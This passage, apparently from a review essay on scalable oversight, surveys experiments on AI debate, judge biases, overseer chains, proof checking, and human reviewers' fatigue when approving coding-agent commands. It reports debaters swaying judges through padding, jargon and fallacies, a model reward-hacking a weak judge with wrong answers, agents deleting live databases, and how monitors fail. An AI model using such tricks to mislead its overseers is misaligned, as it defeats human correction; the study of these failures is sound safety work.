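| Questioned a single AI that argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered another question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
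| Read a debate, then decided by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with confident answers counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement was statistically significant for people who read a debate and answered the same question again, and for both kinds of voting. The single advocate didn't help.

These results fall far short of reliable oversight. After a debate, people still chose the wrong one of two answers 42 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. The best voting method was wrong in more than a third of cases. If a company used such judges to decide which disputed actions an agent could take, at least 34 of every 100 decisions would be wrong.

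The comparison with the single advocate is also weaker than it looks. The debate percentages match 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the arguments and 53 after. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the single-advocate group, so it had more mistakes to correct. After the arguments, the groups were about nine points apart, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few people. The experiment gives good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it works better than a single advocate.

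Voting did more for accuracy than discussion did. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups from answers that people had already given. When people discussed the question, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Independent errors can cancel out in a vote, whereas in a discussion people may talk one another into the same error.

People also had some sense of when they were right. When judges were at least 85 percent confident after a debate, they were correct 75 percent of the time, but only about 28 percent of judgements met that threshold. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and look for more evidence on the rest, but it would still be wrong in a quarter of the cases it acted on.

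The task was simple in that judges lacked facts, which a debater could supply in a few hundred words. Carro and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to work that takes many steps of reasoning, where overseers most need help.

### When the better speaker is wrong

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used AI to generate 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side exploited the judge's first impression, padded its argument, relied on logical fallacies or added professional-sounding jargon. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

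The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. Only 30 percent of the judges could identify the side that had used one. Of those who did, 48 percent chose that side, compared with 63 percent of the others.

The 8.6 points are not an estimate for debates in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and they told the debaters which trick to use. A model trained to win might use such tricks less often or find more effective ones.

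Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because each of the four stories kept the same order throughout. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder.

Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help them. Those who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. But better judges may be drawn to better evidence, so telling everyone to look for it might not raise accuracy by that much. The finding does fit the example of the contracts, where the manager gains most from the debate if she opens the file.

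### When assistance is only deference

Simpler help, such as letting people question the AI, has worked less well than early results suggested. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They seemed to catch the model's mistakes by questioning it closely.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a less impressive explanation, that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, which is hard to explain if the benefit came from cross-examining it.

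A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest adds less as the model improves. Suppose she knows the answers to 10 percent of the questions, and the model is equally accurate on those and the rest. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the pair scores 73 percent. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the pair scores 99.1 percent, so she adds almost nothing. She also can't detect any of the model's errors on the questions where she deferred.

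*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the researchers' own experiment in detail. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on subjects they knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They knew that the model, an OpenAI system from 2023, was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

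Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting its initial answer every time. Of the 192 cases in which that answer was wrong, they got 72 right. The overall scores imply that they also got about 100 cases wrong in which the model's initial answer was right, so, like the caseworker in the benefits office, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

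Some people detected errors through questioning. In 40 of the 72 successes, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model simply switched to the right answer during the conversation.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. This didn't improve their accuracy overall. It did help when the model's initial answer was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs to catch the error, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

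In a second experiment, people checked a model's answers by doing research online. They became more confident even in the incorrect answers. Automation bias could contribute to this, and so could confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An organisation that measures oversight by its reviewers' confidence would therefore count the online research as an improvement.

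Recchia and colleagues limit their negative results to the simple methods they tested, but their standard is useful for any method. A method should do better than the strategy of agreeing with the AI, and it should still do so as the AI improves and the questions get harder.

### How able the judge must be

Most recent experiments replace the human judge with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper and lets researchers vary the judge's ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

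The critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Under the main instructions, the three gains were about 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With simpler instructions, one of them fell to about 7 points. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions.

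Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of just summarising it. The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and both conditions were absent in the same two.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives examples of a success and a failure. In the success, the problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram, with n points whose branch sizes add up to s. The proposer's program tested whether s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so with n = 3 and s = 3 no such tree exists, yet the program would accept the request. The judge didn't need to be able to solve the problem to check this small case. It worked through the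 case, confirmed the objection and rejected a solution it had previously accepted.

In the failed case, a critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge drew up a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence, although tracing a few lines of code would have confirmed it.

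A critic can even discourage checking. In one of the two failed pairings, the judge verified the answer itself in 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, but in 31 percent when a critic took part. Criticism that led judges to check more would be more useful, and an organisation could test for this in advance by giving its judges cases with known answers and watching how they use the criticism.

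The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit to these judges, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. That is encouraging for human overseers, who have little time, because an approver could read one specific objection and check it without following a whole debate.

Other results suggest that a weak judge may be less accurate with a debate than without one. Carro and colleagues found that debate lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4b, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The much more capable GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are well ahead of the judge but not so far ahead that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. Nobody has yet shown where that range lies for people.

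One response is to make the judge's task easier by letting the two AIs change their positions, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The AIs look for the exact point on which they disagree, examine the evidence and try to reach agreement. The judge then reviews that agreement. With weaker AI judges, accuracy was 62.1 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for standard debate.

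This improvement depends on the AIs trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and accept that a dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. The method can therefore help an overseer guard against mistakes but not deception. When the two AIs agree, the judge's ability matters little, which is an advantage if the AIs are honest but a danger if they share an error.

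Debate may be more useful for training AI than for judging finished work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. It soon learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. When a critic also argued against each answer, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at about 75 percent, compared with 73 percent without the critic and 77 percent when the researchers based the reward on the true answers.

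The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can stop a critic from explaining a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think that training models for debate will probably teach them to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

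### Chains of overseers

If a person can't oversee a very strong AI directly, she might oversee a slightly stronger one and have that oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how well such a chain would work. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and rate both players as chess players are rated:

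success = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen rating − overseer rating) / 400))

Here, success is the overseer's chance of winning. That chance is 50 percent when the overseer and the overseen system have equal ratings, and about 9 percent when the system is rated 400 points higher.

Each AI model has a general rating, based on people's comparisons of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it plays each side of a game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing more to gain. The slopes of these lines determine which side benefits as models improve. Skill rose faster with general ability for the overseer in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, but faster for the system trying to get past the overseer in Backdoor Code.

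For a general gap of 400 points, and the best number of steps in each game, the estimated success rates were:

- Debate: 51.7 percent
- Mafia: 13.5 percent
- Backdoor Code: 10.0 percent
- Wargames: 9.4 percent

A judge who picks a side at random in Debate wins half the time, so the 51.7 percent success rate there is close to no oversight, even though it is far higher than the rates in the other games. A random overseer would almost never win those games, so success rates of 9 to 14 percent reflect some skill, but the overseer would still fail at least 86 percent of the time.

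Adding more overseers doesn't always help. Suppose, for example, that general ability helps both sides equally, and the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that overseers play the game 300 points better than opponents of the same general ability.

| Steps in the chain | Overseen system's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
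|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 − 300 = 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 − 300 = −100 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 − 300 = −200 | 76% | 33% |

With two steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 general points stronger and wins 64 percent of the time. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance of success is 41 percent. With four steps, each step is easier still, but all four must succeed. If overseers had no head start, one step would succeed 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent.

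The risk also builds up if developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Suppose a whole chain succeeds 90 percent of the time, a company runs one every year, and a single failure means permanent loss of control. The chance that the company is still in control then falls below half in the seventh year (0.9^7 is about 48 percent).

These figures are useful for seeing how errors accumulate, but not for forecasting. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and calculated the results for chains from fitted curves. They multiplied the probabilities for each step, which assumes that the steps fail independently. But a model that hides a flaw from its overseer might also overlook the same flaw in its successor. The researchers also prompted the models to play adversaries, and such models may behave differently from one that really has something to hide.

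### When a program can check the proof

Mathematics is the most favourable case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the result has a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it.

A Lean proof starts from exact definitions and a theorem. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small checking program accepts or rejects it. The check doesn't require any understanding of fluids, and fatigue and confident language don't affect it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can run the check, so mathematicians don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the formal version.

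A program that checks proofs largely solves the problem of a reader who can't tell whether a step in a long proof holds. However much better the AI is at mathematics, people can rely on its proof without following the reasoning. They still have to trust the checking program, which many people can inspect and reuse, and confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.

Confirming the theorem still takes expertise, though much less than following the proof. OpenAI's result is that a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must allow for an outside force. The official prize problem lists several statements to prove, and OpenAI's result establishes statements C and D. Someone who read only a headline saying the equations "blow up" wouldn't know which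 statements had been proved.

A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) pointed out that a formal check can't show whether you wrote down the right statement. The reader expects this gap to shrink, because people can revise a statement and try again when proofs are easy to produce. The gap matters just as much when people apply formal checks to software or security policies. For example, a correct proof that a file-cleaning agent never deletes anything from the legal folder would not protect contracts stored in a folder called "Misc 2019".

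### Small checks on large claims

Without a formal proof, a person may still be able to verify a claim by testing small parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such tests are enough. The person chooses a check, the AI supplies the details, and she accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers.

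The best checks catch an error wherever it is. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check takes only a few million operations. It multiplies both sides of the equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong answer fails at least half the time, so ten independent checks would all miss it less than once in a thousand times.

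Most claims don't have this structure. If an AI says that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements but the schedule breaks one, checking one requirement at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the problem. The organiser would have to check 95 of the 100 to be 95 percent sure of finding it, which saves very little work. Random checks are much more useful when a false claim produces errors in many places.

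People also make mistakes while checking. If a person does each check correctly 95 percent of the time, and a single mistake is enough to reject a true claim, a true claim passes five checks 77 percent of the time and ten checks 60 percent of the time. Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues show that several easy checks can still be more reliable than one difficult check with the same total effort, if dividing the work makes each part easy enough. They leave the reliability of human checkers to be established for each application, and their simulations used only AI models.

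### Work that no program can check

Much of the work people want from AI has no exact checker. Kenton and colleagues give as examples summarising long documents or the actions of a coding agent, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. Elasky and colleagues add research proposals and experimental plans. A program can confirm that a plan includes a control group, but not that the researchers have thought of every other explanation for the result.

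Software falls in between. Tests show whether a program gives the right output in the cases somebody thought to include, and a formal proof can cover every case, but only for properties somebody wrote down. Neither shows that the program does what its users need.

Even an answer key doesn't check the method behind a correct answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut, skipping the analysis the problem was meant to test. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. The judges also disagreed about what counted as a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, judges from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent.

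An overseer judging work beyond their own knowledge has to rely on critics, votes and samples, and it is difficult to find out how well these methods perform. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems because they could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. They don't yet know whether a critic would help as much with a research proposal, which has no answer key for checking the judge's verdict.

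## Whether attention holds as the number of decisions grows

An overseer who would refuse a dangerous request at nine in the morning may approve it at noon, after three hundred harmless ones. A critic's objections don't help her if she has stopped reading them. Psychologists began studying lapses like this in the 1940s.

### Long watches and rare targets

In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch for brief, occasional signals. They consistently detected fewer after the first half hour (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their own performance reduced or removed it, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) ranks the decrement among the most robust findings in cognitive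 psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause.

The finding applies most directly to live monitoring. The office manager watching a scrolling log can miss the contracts by doing nothing, just as Mackworth's watchers could miss a signal. An approver has something to do because she must answer every request, but the correct answer is nearly always yes.

That creates a different problem, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first study of this, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

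*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell a target from everything else didn't measurably change. The increase in the evidence they wanted wasn't reliably smaller for radiologists and airport security officers than for novices. Small studies reported larger increases than big ones, so the average may be exaggerated.

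An approver who lets a dangerous command through might have recognised it if she had been expecting one. Her reluctance to object is understandable, because if 99 requests in 100 are safe, one that looks slightly odd is probably safe too. Approving it gives her the best chance of being right, but if she is wrong she may lose a database, which is much worse than the few minutes she might waste by refusing a safe request.

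Inattention could also explain many of the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of them to it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a distracted person reports fewer real targets and fewer false ones, much as a person more reluctant to report would. But they suggest different remedies, since a break may restore attention but won't change anyone's expectation that the next request is harmless.

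### Warnings that doctors override

Hospitals have long experience of people answering computer prompts all day. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these warnings (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

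A high override rate can't on its own show that doctors have stopped paying attention, just as a high approval rate can't show this for users of coding agents. Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. But an override can be the right decision, for instance when the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies covering many kinds of alert, found that the share of overrides expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. For drug interactions, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 to over 90 percent. Only five of their 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

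*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York to find out what drives the fatigue. Most of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

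Clinicians with more patients or visits a year were no less likely to accept alerts, and response rates for six newly introduced reminders didn't fall over the following months. The second result may not hold everywhere, since Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate for a new alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. They also compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician under different loads. Still, their data suggest that the number of prompts in one piece of work lowers acceptance more than the total over a year.

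### One dangerous command

Before making auto mode, its automated check, the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people reviewing an agent's commands would approve a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

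The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that 800 were stopped only by the check and 6 only by the tester, and the other two numbers follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

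A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have stopped about 16 at their overall rate. As with the pathologists and their AI, the testers tended to miss the commands that the check also missed.

The testers also got worse with repetition, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

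The low refusal rate near the beginning matters more than the decline. Even then, testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 57 percent of unsafe requests when they saw the exact action, but half of the requests they judged were unsafe, and judging them was their whole task. Anthropic's testers, like most users of coding agents, were trying to get coding done and had little reason to expect danger.

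### Would people take more care with their own code?

The testers were paid to complete a coding session and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer stands to lose her company's database if she approves a command that deletes it, and she knows which database is live. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, chose the dangerous commands and published the result to justify a change it was making. Its account also omits how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped, and a check can reach any detection rate if it blocks enough commands.

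Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent included a seriously damaging action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but manual approval did no better even though these users had something at stake.

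Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than other developers. Perhaps they use agents more heavily, but knowing about the danger didn't make them review every action closely.

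The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and approving one type of action without much thought may be sensible if that type is harmless. The survey does show that developers can care about their code and still not examine the commands that produced it. Reviewing the code would not reveal that one of those commands had deleted a database, even if the code itself was excellent.

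Time pressure may be another reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Refusing can also create more work, because agents generally then look for another route, which may need permission too.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

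The testers' sessions were short, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months as they reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. Yu and colleagues divided the 11,429 reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done, from fewest to most. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first group and 42.4 percent in the last. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

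Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's record gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, so they weren't approving automatically. Claude Code users, by comparison, approve 97 percent of permission prompts.

Better code could explain part of the change. The main agents in the study were all updated during 2025. If more of their code deserved approval, a reviewer with unchanged standards and effort would approve more of it and comment less, because reviewers usually comment to point out something to fix.

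Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. The argument is weaker because reviewers also approved more changes, which could itself reduce comments. If reviewers commented only on changes they didn't approve, and always left 1.4 comments on those, the rise in approvals from 27.9 to 42.4 percent would cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, nearly all of the observed drop. Real reviewers do comment on changes they approve, so the assumption is too simple, but the calculation shows that comments can fall without reviewers taking less care.

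Other evidence in the study suggests that the reviewers changed. Approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, whereas an update to an agent should affect all reviewers at once. This test is weak, because each reviewer's experience grows as time passes and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 to 29.1 percent during the first half of 2025, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But they could have been growing careless about agents' changes, or correctly noticing that agents had improved.

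Yu and colleagues showed that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that their oversight got worse. They had no measure of code quality, and they say that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Testing whether oversight got worse would require comparing how many faulty changes reviewers approved early on and later.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If attention runs out, asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. A program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C cases and then declines:

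reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (cases reviewed − C), but never below 0.2

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case. The chance of catching one then falls to 60 percent by the 45th case and 20 percent by the 65th, where it stays.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need a person's approval. Sending too few to the reviewer lets dangerous actions through unseen. Sending too many uses up her attention on harmless ones before the dangerous ones arrive. The best result lies in between:

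| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, the system is safer when the reviewer, who has a capacity of 25, gets 45 fewer actions to review. Sending her every action lets 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending her 64 percent of the actions lets 42 percent through.

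No real person took part. Turan says that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to data from people. The set of actions was also unusual, because two-thirds were dangerous and Turan had picked many of them to be hard for the program to score. When real requests are mostly harmless and easy to recognise, a program could remove many more of them from review while keeping the dangerous ones.

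Two of Turan's assumptions don't fit the evidence well. The first is that a reviewer's reliability depends on the total number of cases she has seen and doesn't recover after a break. But Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest, and Ancker and colleagues found no effect of yearly workload. The second is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. If she caught 17 percent of dangerous actions when fresh and 5 percent when tired, at least 83 percent would get through however many the program sent her. Finding a better way to detect dangerous actions would then matter much more than choosing exactly what share of actions to send her.

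### A thousand requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and testers stop 17 percent of dangerous commands during their first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. These rates, from Anthropic's experiment, give a rough idea of how many dangerous requests each arrangement would catch.

| Who reviews the requests | Dangerous requests stopped (of 10) | Dangerous requests that go ahead |
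|---|---|---|
| One person, all 1,000 in one sitting | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| People at the testers' average rate | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| A fresh person after every 50 requests | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| The automated check | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| The automated check and a person at the average rate | 9.0 | 1.0 |

At the average rate, there is a 23 percent chance (0.864^10) that people stop none of the ten dangerous requests. Keeping every reviewer fresh stops about one more request than having one exhausted person review everything. Adding a person to the check stops, on average, less than 0.1 more.

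A real company's numbers could be quite different. Its staff might be more careful than the testers, and its dangerous requests might be harder for the check to detect than the researchers' commands, which were chosen to be clearly dangerous. The table also leaves out mistaken blocks. If the check wrongly stopped 2 percent of the 990 harmless requests, it would interrupt the agent about 20 times. Human reviewers would have to be roughly five times as good as the fresh testers to match the check in this example, which is a large gap for better working conditions alone to close.

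### Fewer requests

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often, for example by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when a command needs something outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent.

If the same cut applied to the example and left all ten dangerous requests among the remaining 160, one request in 16 would be dangerous instead of one in 100. At the measured rates, a single reviewer handling them in one sitting would stop about 0.9 instead of 0.6. She might do better, since research on rare targets suggests that people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Four fresh reviewers could cover the 160 requests, compared with 20 for the original thousand.

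The benefit depends on which requests are removed. A sandbox that reliably contains harmless commands lets them run without review, so a larger share of the requests that reach the reviewer are dangerous. An automated check that blocks nine of the ten dangerous requests and passes everything else to her has the opposite effect. Only about one in 990 of the requests she sees is then dangerous, so she has even less reason to expect one. The check still helps by stopping nine dangerous requests, but she will probably catch a smaller share of those that reach her than she would have without it.

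Users also reduce the number of approval requests themselves, often crudely. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit almost anything. Of the 290 reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 described cases in which users had turned approval off, and 31 described cases in which the approval prompt gave too little information for users to decide.

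Hospitals have found that fewer warnings don't necessarily get more attention. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found an override rate of 90 percent, even after hospitals had significantly reduced the number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest removing repeats first. An agent could ask once about a folder instead of asking about each file, or hold its changes for a single review at the end. More informative approval screens also help. Users push back more often on whole plans than on single commands.

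### Breaks and rotation

Rotation gives each reviewer a rest before her attention fades. Mackworth's results support rotation. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention, and a company can fit such interruptions into a reviewer's shift.

In the example, replacing the reviewer after every 50 requests raises the number of dangerous requests stopped from 0.6 to 1.7. More rest would not raise it further, because a rested person still expects the next request to be safe.

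Yu and colleagues recommend a slower kind of rotation for code review, so that no one person handles too large a share of an agent's changes. If reviewers approve changes more readily over time because of habituation, this should slow it down. But if they have learned to recognise which changes are sound, rotation replaces them with people who don't know the agent's habits.

They also suggest auditing long unbroken runs of approvals. This makes sense for code changes that reviewers approve about 40 percent of the time, because ten approvals in a row would be very unusual. It is nearly useless for permission prompts, because if one request in 100 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer will approve about a hundred in a row between refusals.

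Several other ways of making people search more carefully have done badly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts to reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate these misses, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not change how much worse they did when targets were rare. Evidence on having two people search the same image is mixed.

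### Planted test cases

The more promising approach is to make danger seem less rare. Airport security systems in many countries add a fake image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notify the screener immediately when she has spotted it. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, or for a T or an O among similar shapes. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In an experiment with 32 students, this raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, without a significant increase in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, using bursts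 of frequent targets, also helped people find rare ones but increased false alarms.

The improvement didn't spread to other kinds of target. When every planted target was a T, students found more real Ts but no more real Os. Eye tracking showed that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the planted letter, without inspecting more of the display.

This is a serious restriction for an overseer. Planting commands that delete databases should make her quicker to notice such commands. It probably wouldn't help her notice an innocent-looking report.csv that contains raw invoice rows, unless she had also met similar planted cases. A company can only plant dangers that somebody has thought of, and those are also the easiest to write automated checks for.

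Feedback also has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing there. A reviewer should therefore be told which planted cases she caught or missed, but confirming after every ordinary approval that it was safe could make her more reluctant to report problems.

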